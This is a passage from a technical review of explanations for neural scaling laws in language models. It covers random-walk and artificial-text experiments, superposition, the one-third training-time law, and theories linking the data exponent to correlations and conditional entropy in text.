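A power law in D is unsurprising on this task, because simple counting produces one. Barkeshli and colleagues show that a learner that estimates each transition probability from how often the transition occurs in D tokens has an excess loss of about half the number of free probabilities divided by D. The main graph has 98,392 free probabilities, so the excess loss is about 49,000/D, or 0.05 nats after a million tokens. Bahri and colleagues' variance-limited scaling has the same 1/D form and doesn't depend on the spectrum either. The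 claim that *every* scaling law needs power-law data was therefore already false. But counting doesn't explain why the Transformers improved more slowly than 1/D.

The power law in N is more surprising, because even the smallest model in the study can probably store the graph. That model has a width of 128 and, when trained on this graph, about 1.4 million parameters, 14 times the number of free probabilities. Its higher loss is therefore more likely due to training than to a lack of capacity. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to optimize and reach a given loss in fewer steps. They add that the power law in N might disappear if each size were trained with the best possible optimizer and settings.

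It is less certain that these curves are power laws. The only alternative tested was an exponential. This was a sensible choice because the linear theory predicts an exponential for equally frequent tokens, since gradient descent would then learn every row of Kunstner and Bach's bigram model at the same speed. But other curves can also resemble a power law. For example, a sum of two terms that fall as 1/√D and 1/D is not a power law, but it falls with a log-log slope of exactly 0.75 where the terms are equal. The model sizes span a factor of about 300 at most, and the fitted exponents were sensitive to the range of points included.

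The exponents also change with the size of the graph. On the 50,000-node graph, α_D is 1.36, which means that loss falls faster with more data than it would with counting. This graph also has the poorest fits, so the value probably describes a transitional part of the curve.

None of these exponents is as low as those in the refitted DeepMind formula, so power-law data could still be necessary for *slow* scaling. This is true in Hutter's model, where Zipf's law pushes the exponent below 1. The 1,000-node graph weakens the case for this, since both exponents are near 0.7 without power-law data. But scaling there is still faster than for language, because halving the loss takes a model 2.8 times larger, compared with 7 times for language.

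A power law could also develop inside the network. Barkeshli and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure the models' activations. If the activations did follow a power law, power-law features might still explain the power-law loss, but the power law would not come from the text.

The experiment thus shows that scaling laws can arise without power laws in the data, but it leaves open whether language models would scale as they do without power laws in text. In a summary for general readers, Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that scaling laws are "a broad feature of sequence learning". The experiment is limited evidence for that claim, because in its task only the current token helps predict the next one.

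### From token pairs to real language

A second series of experiments made artificial text more like language step by step. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which used only the frequencies of adjacent token pairs in FineWeb-Edu and left out the rarest pairs. For the next texts, Barkeshli and colleagues trained Transformers with one, two and four layers on FineWeb-Edu and sampled from them. They then trained new two-layer models on each text:

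| Training text | Estimated entropy (nats per token) | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer Transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer Transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| FineWeb-Edu, same training setup | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| FineWeb-Edu, standard setup | 3.18 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The entropy estimate is rough because it is simply the lowest irreducible loss in any of the fits. Results for the four-layer text were nearly identical to those for the two-layer text, perhaps because a two-layer model can't capture the differences between them.

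All of these texts inherit the uneven token frequencies of the web pages, so this series can't test whether scaling laws require such frequencies, but it can test whether the frequencies determine the exponent. Bigram text has almost the same frequencies as real text, both for single tokens and for adjacent pairs, yet its α_N is about twice as large. Most of the drop in α_N occurs between the bigram text and the one-layer text, where context beyond the previous token first matters. So Zipf's law for tokens can't determine α_N. The data exponent stays near 0.5 throughout and could still depend on something that the texts share.

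The last two rows use the same text but different training methods. The first uses maximal update parameterisation, which sets initial weights and learning rates so that features keep changing even in very wide networks. The second uses the standard parameterisation, with longer passages and larger batches. Switching from the first method to the second lowers α_N from 0.50 to 0.35, so halving the reducible loss takes a model 7 times larger instead of 4 times larger. Under the first method, real text has the same α_N as the two-layer text, so whether α_N keeps falling all the way to natural language depends on the choice of row.

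### Superposition and layer width

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a geometric explanation for why loss falls as a power law in model size. A language model represents far more tokens and concepts than its layers have dimensions, so the vectors that represent them overlap (superposition), which causes errors.

Liu, Liu and Gore studied this in a toy model adapted from the AI company Anthropic. Each example contains n features, and feature k is active with probability p_k. The network compresses the n values into m dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them, with squared error as the loss. To control superposition, they changed the weight decay, which normally pulls weights towards zero. With ordinary decay, the network mainly represented the most frequent features (weak superposition). Reversed decay pushed every feature's vector towards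 length 1, so the network represented all of them (strong superposition).

Under weak superposition, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features the network does not represent. If the frequency of the k-th most frequent feature falls as k^-s, with s above 1, and the network represents the m most frequent features, the loss falls as m^-(s−1). This is the linear theory's result for an even target. When the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly, the loss did not follow a power law.

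Under strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. If feature j is active, the output for feature i has an error that depends on the inner product of their vectors. In m dimensions, the squared overlaps of a unit vector with m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the squared overlap of two randomly oriented unit vectors averages 1/m. Training can't improve much on this, because when vectors far outnumber dimensions, the largest squared overlap must be at least about 1/m. The loss is therefore roughly proportional to 1/m, and the experiments gave an exponent near 1 for all three frequency curves.

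#### Where frequencies matter again

Only about m²/2 vectors can have overlaps this small and even, and the rarer features beyond that number overlap more. In the experiments, the width exponent was about 1 or 2(s − 1), whichever was larger, so feature frequencies affect it only when s exceeds 1.5. Token frequencies have s near 1, well below that threshold.

This rule is an observation, and it is puzzling. With s = 1.2, rare features could add a term that falls only as m^-0.4. Such a term would eventually dominate one that falls as 1/m, yet the rule gives the faster decay, 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore say they can't predict the transition. The problem disappears if tokens are the only features, because a width of 768 has room for about 295,000 nearly perpendicular vectors, but nobody knows how many other features a language model needs.

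#### Evidence from language models

Liu, Liu and Gore studied four public families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that the mean squared overlap between token vectors in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. After allowing for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, they found that the rest fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. DeepMind's models gave a similar width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06, calculated from a parameter-count exponent α_N of 0.35 and parameter counts that grew as m^2.52.

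Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in their review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that these measurements support an interpretation of the output layer but "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network". The 1/m prediction also depends on the feature frequencies. Shi and colleagues propose testing whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the frequencies.

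There are other reasons to be careful about the match. Variance-limited scaling also gives a loss proportional to 1/m when the dataset is fixed and the network becomes very wide. Width and depth grow together in these model families, so the fitted exponent includes any benefit from extra layers. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that width and depth should make similar contributions if designers balance them well, but their toy model has no depth.

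The random walks provide a rough independent check on the role of superposition. The model must represent the graph's 8,192 nodes in at most 4,096 dimensions, which should favour superposition. Between widths of 128 and 4,096, the number of parameters grows on average as m^1.65. An α_N of 1.03 therefore means that the loss falls roughly as m^-1.7, much faster than the 1/m expected from superposition. Superposition may contribute to the curve, but it doesn't predict the exponent on its own.

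### The one-third law for training time

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the power law in training time to softmax and cross-entropy, the functions at the end of a language model. The last layer gives every token a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total, and cross-entropy measures the loss. When only a few of the many possible tokens are plausible, the distribution is peaked. To produce a peaked distribution, the model needs large differences between scores, which take a long time to grow.

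Suppose that the model already ranks the tokens correctly and still has to learn the overall scale c of its scores. The correct scale is much larger than c. The exponent follows in four steps:

1. A context adds much to the loss only if its two leading tokens are nearly tied, with a gap of less than about 1/c before scaling. In other contexts the model is already confident and correct.
2. If gaps near zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, the share of contexts with such a near-tie is proportional to 1/c, and so is the loss.
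3. Gradient descent increases c at a speed proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/c².
4. Therefore c³ grows in proportion to training time t, so c ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^-(1/3).

Halving this part of the loss requires doubling c, which takes 8 times as much training. The variable t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With a constant learning rate and a single pass over the data, t is proportional to D, so the law also predicts an α_D of about 1/3.

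The derivation does not assume a power law in the data. In a one-layer toy model with 128 classes, the loss followed the derived power law when the target probabilities were peaked and fell almost exponentially when they were nearly flat. The exponent stayed near 1/3 when Liu and colleagues gave the toy model power-law data, added layers or switched to handwritten digits.

The law holds only while c is large but still far below its target, and it isn't clear how long that stage lasts for language. From DeepMind's estimate of irreducible loss, Liu and colleagues calculate that the target is at least 6.87, while the law starts when c is around 4.55. If the target were exactly 6.87, reaching it would take only 3.4 times as much training as reaching 4.55. The true target may be much higher, and real scores don't follow the bell curve that the calculation assumes, so this estimate doesn't establish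 how long the stage lasts.

#### The evidence from Pythia

The developers of Pythia published checkpoints from many stages of training, which allows a direct test. Liu and colleagues fitted each model's loss with a power of t plus a constant. The exponents were close to 1/3, and the curves for different model sizes overlapped after they subtracted the constants. Results were similar for OLMo, another public series. DeepMind's original α_D of 0.285 and the refitted 0.366 lie on either side of 1/3.

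The scale of Pythia's output scores first grew at about the rate the simple derivation predicted. It then stopped growing while the loss continued to fall, which didn't fit the derivation. Liu and colleagues attributed the later drop in loss to changes in the direction of the weights.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026), a follow-up, offers a different explanation. Attention, the part of a Transformer that selects relevant earlier tokens, also uses softmax. When attention should concentrate on a few tokens, its scores must also grow large. The paper shows that any softmax in the network can slow training in this way, and that the exponent is the same for almost any reasonable loss function, including squared error.

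In Pythia's later layers, many attention heads (units that each select tokens in their own way) had very peaked distributions. Some heads' scores kept growing roughly as t^(1/3) late in training, while the output layer's scores did not. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore then trained a 160-million-parameter model to copy another model's output scores with squared error, which removes the output softmax from training. Some attention scores still grew as t^(1/3), and the tail of the loss still had an exponent near 1/3. This is better evidence than a matching exponent alone, because the effect remained after the experiment removed one proposed cause. A further experiment could test whether making attention less peaked makes the loss fall faster.

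#### Noise and rare tasks

Liu and colleagues assumed smooth gradient descent, while real training uses small, noisy batches. In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) solved a one-layer classifier with this noise included. At a constant learning rate, the loss and the error rate (the share of wrong first choices) both fall as t^-(1/3), where t now counts training steps. Only the error rate's power law comes from the noise. Without noise, the loss would keep the same exponent, but the error rate would fall faster than any power of t.

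The learning-rate schedule can move the error and loss exponents in opposite directions. For example, if the learning rate falls as t^-0.5, the error exponent rises to 0.42 and the loss exponent drops to 0.17. A forecaster therefore can't simply use the loss exponent to predict how often a model is right.

Kühn and colleagues also added Zipf's law by dividing a problem into many sub-tasks, whose frequencies fall as k^-s, and letting the classifier learn each one separately. The total error has an exponent of 1/3 or 1 − 1/s, whichever is smaller. The second value equals Hutter's data exponent. With s = 1.2, the exponent is 0.17, so because of the rare sub-tasks the total error doesn't show the one-third law, even though each sub-task follows it. The law becomes visible again if the model has room for only the most common sub-tasks, because its error then approaches a floor as t^-(1/3). Kühn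 and colleagues suggest that the Pythia models may be in this situation, since each trained for a long time at a fixed size. The error rate of the largest, with 12 billion parameters, approached its floor with an exponent compatible with 1/3.

If this is right, the exponent near 1/3 is compatible with power laws in the data, and we can infer from it only that they are not the slowest part of training at that stage. Kühn and colleagues say that their theory doesn't make data structure irrelevant.

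#### How universal is it?

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained Transformers with softmax and cross-entropy in a single pass, but found an α_D of 0.75 for random walks and 0.55 for bigram text. These targets may not be peaked enough for the one-third law to apply, since a walk is equally likely to go to any of about 13 neighbours. Consistent with this, α_D falls towards 1/3 in the artificial texts as entropy falls. But for real language it ranged from 0.36 to 0.55, depending on the depth and training setup. The learning rate also varied between runs, so D may not be a good measure of t.

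*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts a different universal exponent. In a model where one network learns from another, it finds that superposition gives a training-time exponent of about 1, whatever the statistics of the data. Without superposition, the exponent depends on the data. Language models appear to have both superposition and peaked softmax distributions. If both effects add separate terms to the loss, the term with exponent one-third should dominate late in training because it decays more slowly, but neither theory proves that the effects combine in this way.

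### What each account implies for extrapolation

The random-walk experiments have no accompanying theory to predict where the curve should bend, but they suggest that N partly measures how easily a model trains. If so, a better optimizer could change α_N, and a curve fitted to models trained with the old optimizer would be misleading. Better tuning of small models could also change how they scale.

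Under superposition, the loss depends on width, so α_N depends on how designers scale width with parameter count. If the parameter count grows as m^2.52, where m is the width, a loss proportional to 1/m gives α_N = 0.40. Adding only layers would leave the interference unchanged, so the loss curve would flatten. Liu, Liu and Gore expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where designers have mainly added layers.

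The number of features sets another limit. If the only features were 50,000 tokens, the smallest possible overlap at a width of 10,000 would be 20% below 1/m, and interference could vanish once the width reached 50,000. The loss would then fall faster than the power law predicts. Liu reports no sign of saturation in the overlaps so far, which suggests that the number of necessary features far exceeds current widths.

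The one-third law predicts that the loss will fall slowly but steadily during training until the scores approach their targets, after which it should fall faster towards its floor. More diverse or cleaner text could change the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent. Improving the exponent would require a different optimizer or architecture, for example one that first picks a group of likely tokens and so avoids such peaked distributions.

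Liu combines these ideas in a single formula:

L = E + A/m + B/ℓ + C/t^(1/3)

Here ℓ is the number of layers, and A, B and C are constants. The depth term assumes that layers do similar work and reduce errors by averaging. If width and depth grow in proportion, the first two terms together give α_N = 1/3. A fit to about 200 of DeepMind's data points, with the exponents left free and D in place of t, gave exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. These match the predicted exponents well, though the standard formula gives α_D = 0.366 for nearly the same runs. Both data exponents are near 1/3, but they differ by more than their stated errors, so the choice of formula adds uncertainty that those errors don't include.

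Under this formula, extrapolating from N alone is unreliable because the loss also depends on how the parameters are divided between width and depth. If the width and depth terms are equal, doubling only the width quadruples the parameters but cuts the sum of the two terms by 25%. Increasing width and depth by the same factor to reach that parameter count would cut the sum by 37%.

Liu draws two stronger conclusions. The first is that the three terms will not level off above zero at any finite scale. This follows if the formula is right, but the fit can't establish it beyond the range of the data. The second is that once the text is diverse enough, training needs more steps rather than more new text. That condition matters, because extra distinct text still lowered the loss in Xu and colleagues' experiments with repeated text. A forecaster who expects text to run out needs to know how much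 text is diverse enough, which the one-third law doesn't specify.

Training the same models on texts with different frequency curves could help distinguish between these accounts. α_D should change if frequencies set it, but should stay near 1/3 if peaked softmax distributions set it and the texts are equally predictable. The experiment would need to match the texts' entropy and use the same learning-rate schedule for every model, since a difference in either could change the measured exponent.

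## Predicting the data exponent from correlations in text

No one has reliably predicted a measured exponent from token frequencies alone. The most successful attempt to calculate the data exponent α_D from text uses two other statistics, which describe how tokens depend on earlier tokens. That attempt grew out of work on artificial grammars, where researchers can add or remove Zipf's law and see what changes.

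### Artificial grammars

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generated sequences from a tree of rules. A rule replaces the class label at the top with s symbols, further rules replace each of those with s more, and the symbols after L levels are the tokens. Each level has a vocabulary of v symbols, with m possible rules for each symbol. No two symbols can produce the same group, so anyone who knows the rules can work back up the tree from the tokens. To add Zipf's law, they made the frequencies of the rules at one level fall as k^-(1+a), where k is a rule's frequency rank.

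In the classification task, a network sees the whole sequence and predicts its label. A single unfamiliar group of tokens usually makes the answer wrong, so rare rules dominate the error, which falls with Hutter's exponent, a/(1+a). The hierarchy only delays the start of the power law, to about v × m^(L−1) examples. With v = m = 100, that is 10,000 examples for two levels and a million for three.

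Next-token prediction works differently because a network can improve by using more distant tokens. It first learns the rules behind the last group of s tokens, and during this stage the loss does fall with exponent a/(1+a), but only towards the best value possible with such a short context. To go lower, the network must use tokens that share only a more distant ancestor with the one it is predicting, and these correlations are weaker. Each further level takes m² times as much data and multiplies the remaining excess loss by m/v^(s−1). With s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8, a level takes 64 times the data and cuts the excess loss 4-fold, so

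α_D = ln 4 / ln 64 = 1/3

Zipf's law multiplies the amount of data needed at every level beyond the first by the same factors, and the excess loss by another constant. On logarithmic axes, this shifts and smooths the steps of the curve without changing its overall slope. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart trained Transformers on four-level grammars, with rule frequencies ranging from uniform to concentrated on a single rule per symbol, and the slopes agreed with the prediction. However, four levels give only a few steps for estimating a slope, and every sentence in these grammars has the same tree shape.

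### From correlations to an exponent

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart, 2026) replaces the levels of the grammar with distances in real text, and its theory requires two measurements.

One is the covariance between tokens n positions apart. For tokens μ and ν it is

C_μν(n) = P(μ, with ν n positions later) − P(μ)P(ν)

The earlier covariance matrix for single tokens described one position, whereas this one compares two. Its largest singular value measures the strongest association between the positions, and the theory assumes that this falls as n^-β. (This β is unrelated to the one in Dębowski's derivation.)

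The other is the conditional entropy H_n, the lowest loss that any model could reach if it saw only the previous n tokens. The theory assumes that H_n approaches its limit H_∞ as n^-γ. The exponent then follows in four steps:

1. Frequencies estimated from D tokens have sampling errors of order D^-1/2, so a model can't distinguish a weaker correlation from noise.
2. Setting n^-β equal to D^-1/2 gives the longest distance at which a correlation is detectable, n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).
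3. If a model can't use tokens beyond n* and makes good use of the nearer ones, its loss is close to H_n*.
4. The reducible loss is then proportional to (n*)^-γ, which is D^-(γ/(2β)).

Hence α_D = γ/(2β).

The main assumption, made in the third step, is that the model quickly learns to use the tokens within its reach. If its errors in using them shrink only as D^-δ, and δ is smaller than γ/(2β), then α_D equals δ instead.

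The grammar in the example above is a special case. Each time the distance doubles, the correlation falls by a factor of 8 and the excess entropy by a factor of 4, so β = 3, γ = 2 and α_D is again 1/3.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues measured both exponents in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
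| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Growth in usable context with 10 times the data | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Data needed to halve the reducible loss | about 40-fold | about 140-fold |

An earlier version of the paper gave γ as 0.34 and 0.27, which changes the predictions only slightly, to 0.19 and 0.14.

### How well the prediction holds

To test the formula, the researchers trained GPT-2-style models with about 98 million parameters on different amounts of each text, and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. For WikiText, they also trained models with 274 million and 600 million parameters. They tuned the training for each dataset size and usually went through the text 8 to 20 times, so that only the amount of distinct text would limit performance. D is therefore the number of distinct tokens.

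The most demanding test splits the loss by context length. Let L_n be the loss on predictions for which the model has exactly n previous tokens. Each n gives a different curve of L_n against D, because a longer context allows a lower loss but takes more data to exploit. The theory predicts that the curves will coincide if L_n is multiplied by n^γ and D is divided by n^(2β). The curves for the GPT-2-style models nearly coincided on both datasets, and the match got visibly worse when β was moved outside its error range. This is better evidence than one correct exponent, because the test uses only two values measured in advance, γ and β, to align a whole family of curves.

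The LLaMA-style models fitted less well. Their curves aligned best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88 ± 0.06. With β at 0.65, the formula would give an α_D of 0.25, but the models' overall loss was compatible with 0.185. The paper does not explain this discrepancy.

For the GPT-2-style models, the slope of the overall loss was close to the prediction:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
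|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149–0.175 | |

The TinyStories slope gradually falls as the fit includes more points, and with all 12 its range barely overlaps the predicted one. The measured and predicted ranges also aren't quite comparable, because the measured ones are 95% intervals while the predicted ones extend only one standard error each way. A 95% interval for the WikiText prediction would run from about 0.09 to 0.19, so halving the reducible loss could take from 40 to almost 2,000 times as much data.

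Most of that uncertainty comes from β. In WikiText the correlations follow a broken power law with an extra peak near n = 10, and the estimate uses six distances between 1 and 32.

γ has a different weakness. Nobody can count how often every long context occurs, so Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues estimated the conditional entropies from the losses of their own models at the largest D. Such losses are upper bounds on the true entropies, and for WikiText only the first three points had clearly converged. On TinyStories, three kinds of model gave consistent values of γ, which suggests that it describes the text and not the architecture. But a forecaster still has to train or borrow a good model before predicting how models improve.

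The experiments also cover only short contexts, with a usable length of a few tens of tokens even with the most data. If WikiText's β of 0.94 held at every distance, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 10,000 would take about 55,000 times as much text. The paper says its most pressing open question is whether the mechanism still holds at trillions of tokens and contexts of 100,000.

The theory doesn't cover the parameter exponent α_N, which may still depend partly on token frequencies. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, studied a simple model that has fixed random embeddings and uses only the current token as context. They derived how its loss depends on its width, its vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent, and their predictions closely matched experiments on WikiText and OpenWebText. But Barkeshli and colleagues' comparison of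 bigram text with real text showed that token frequencies can't be the whole explanation when contexts are longer.

### What happened to the irreducible loss

The formula describes the loss above H_∞, but both γ and the measured slopes come from straight lines fitted to the total loss on logarithmic axes, without subtracting H_∞.

The two omissions partly cancel. If the loss at D tokens is H_n*, then its slope against D is the slope of H_n against n multiplied by 1/(2β). This holds for any shape of H_n, with or without a floor. The agreement therefore supports the idea that more data lets a model use longer contexts, but it doesn't show that 0.185 and 0.141 are the exponents in the standard formula. For example, in the refitted DeepMind formula with unlimited parameters, the total loss falls with an average slope of 0.17 between 100 million and a billion tokens, although α_D is 0.366.

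Fits that include a loss floor give a much higher α_D for web text. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained about 0.5 for FineWeb-Edu in their standard setup, and an average of 0.41 when they fitted each model size in the DeepMind data separately. A slope of 0.141 in the total loss corresponds to an α_D of 0.5 if the floor makes up 72% of the loss.

A fitted floor can also make the exponent too high. The FineWeb-Edu models saw at most 100 tokens of context, so their floor includes loss that a longer context would remove. Suppose γ = 0.3 and β = 0.9, which gives α_D = 0.17. If we subtract H_100 instead of H_∞, the remaining loss falls with an average exponent of 0.35 as the usable context grows from 3 tokens to 30. Even if the theory is right, a fit to short-context models could therefore give an exponent about twice as high as predicted.

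The missing floor weakens one of the paper's supporting checks. To show that models learn quickly within the usable context, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues measured δ for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that it always exceeded γ/(2β). But they subtracted a floor when estimating δ and not when estimating γ. Subtracting a floor raises the estimated exponent, so this inconsistency makes the check easier to pass.

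### Measuring Hilberg's hypothesis

One can estimate γ without knowing the entropy floor H_∞ by measuring how much the entropy falls when the context length n doubles. If H_n − H_∞ is proportional to n^-γ, so is H_n − H_2n.

The assumption that H_n follows a power law long predates language models. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed an experiment by Claude Shannon in which people guessed the next letter of a text. Hilberg argued that conditional entropy falls as n^-0.5 with no floor. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) calls the evidence for this "meager", since it covered contexts of up to 100 letters. A relaxed version of Hilberg's hypothesis allows a positive floor and any decay exponent γ between 0 and 1. Dębowski's derivation uses the same idea in terms of total information, where the growth exponent is 1 − γ.

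Unlike Zipf's law, the relaxed hypothesis distinguishes language from random typing. In the simple typing-monkey model, H_n does not fall as n increases. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), even generalised versions of the model couldn't produce text that satisfied the hypothesis at every length.

*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) measured how much doubling the context improves the predictions of four open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The test set was 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents, each up to 131,008 tokens long. At fixed positions in each document, a model predicted the same 32 tokens with contexts of different lengths. The gain from each doubling shrank as a power law in context length over a thousandfold range, with no plateau.

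| Source of the estimate | γ |
|---|---|
| Hilberg's reading of Shannon's experiment | 0.5 |
| Text compression programs | about 0.12 |
| GPT-2-style models, no floor subtracted | 0.265 and 0.325 |
| Doubling the context, books | 0.27–0.36 |
| Doubling the context, scientific documents | 0.31–0.38 |

The compression figure comes from a growth exponent of 0.88, which *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* quotes as nearly the same across languages. Lufkin and colleagues object that such work measures how a compressor improves as it sees more data, not how much a longer context helps. Their own method gives two estimates that should be equal if the power law were exact, but the second, from the total information that one passage gives about the next, was about 0.06 higher for every model.

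With γ between 0.27 and 0.38 and β near 0.9, the formula gives an α_D between 0.15 and 0.21. The missing floor in γ therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between the predicted exponents and those for web text. With a γ of 0.3, an α_D of 0.366 requires a β of about 0.4, and an α_D of 0.5 requires a β of 0.3. To match these exponents, correlations in web text would have to fade much more slowly than those measured in WikiText.

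In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the mutual information between characters, which is how much one character reveals about another at a given distance. In C4, a large collection of web pages, it fell roughly as the distance to the power −0.12 at long range and remained measurable over thousands of characters. Weak correlations have a mutual information proportional to the square of their covariance, so β, the exponent for the decay of covariance with distance, would be only 0.06. If tokens behaved the same way, doubling the usable context would require only 9% more data. Distance would then hardly limit the model, and α_D would depend on how fast it learns within its context. However, this figure describes characters at long range, whereas Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues tested tokens at short distances. In English Wikipedia,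 the correlations were weaker and seemed to drop more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

Scheibner and colleagues also tracked a 1.7-billion-parameter model during training. Its loss with short contexts soon approached its final value, while its loss with long contexts fell much more slowly. The theory predicts this order, although the observation comes from different times in one training run, not from training on a series of datasets.

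The power law doesn't hold for every kind of text. In software code, Lufkin and colleagues found that the gain per doubling stayed flat up to about a thousand characters and then declined. In computer-checkable mathematical proofs, it peaked at a few hundred characters and then fell. In Scheibner and colleagues' measurements, poetry seemed to reach a genuine plateau. A model trained on a mixture with a lot of code may therefore have no single γ, and its α_D could depend on the mixture's proportions.

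### A power law in distance, not in frequency

Like the original argument, this theory derives a power law in the loss from a power law in the covariance of the data. But here the power law in the data describes how the strongest correlation weakens with distance, whereas premise 2 is about the eigenvalues of one matrix, ordered by rank. The theory's formula uses only the largest singular value of the covariance matrix at each distance.

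We can't derive β or γ from Zipf's law. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, distinguish Zipf's law, a statistic of single positions, from correlations, which involve pairs of positions. When Lufkin and colleagues split the context into 24-token chunks and rearranged all but the nearest chunk, the context became less informative, although it contained the same words.

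Hierarchy is a more natural source of a power law in distance. In a tree with two branches per node, tokens whose nearest common ancestor is ℓ levels up are about 2^ℓ positions apart. If every level multiplies their correlation by the same factor q, the correlation falls exponentially with ℓ but as a power of distance. A q of 0.54 gives an exponent β of 0.88, the value for TinyStories. Kühn and Rosenow confirmed in simulated grammars that these power laws hold across a wide range of rule probabilities and sampling settings. Real sentences have trees of varying shape, and nobody has derived the β of an actual corpus from its grammar.

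The theory also conflicts with premise 5, that large networks scale as linear models do. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect kernel methods and shallow networks to scale worse, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length and these methods can't learn quickly enough from so many. They expect only a network that learns which contexts are equivalent, as a deep network can in the artificial grammars, to reach the exponent γ/(2β). They haven't tested this on natural text, but the shortfall of neural tangent kernels on images is consistent with it.

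β and γ also don't account for every scaling law. In Barkeshli and colleagues' random walks, H_n stops falling at n = 1, but the loss still followed a power law in D. In this theory's terms, all of that improvement happens within the usable context.

It is also unclear whether γ/(2β) is the largest exponent any learner can achieve. On some artificial grammars, convolutional networks improve faster with data than the formula predicts. They apply the same operation at every position, so they can pool evidence that the theory treats separately for each distance. If an architecture could pool evidence this way for language, α_D would be larger for the same text.

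For a given architecture, the theory predicts where the data curve should bend. Its slope should change when the usable context reaches a distance where correlations begin to decay at a different rate, as they do in WikiText. The curve should flatten when the usable context reaches the model's maximum context or the typical document length, which is under 200 tokens for TinyStories.
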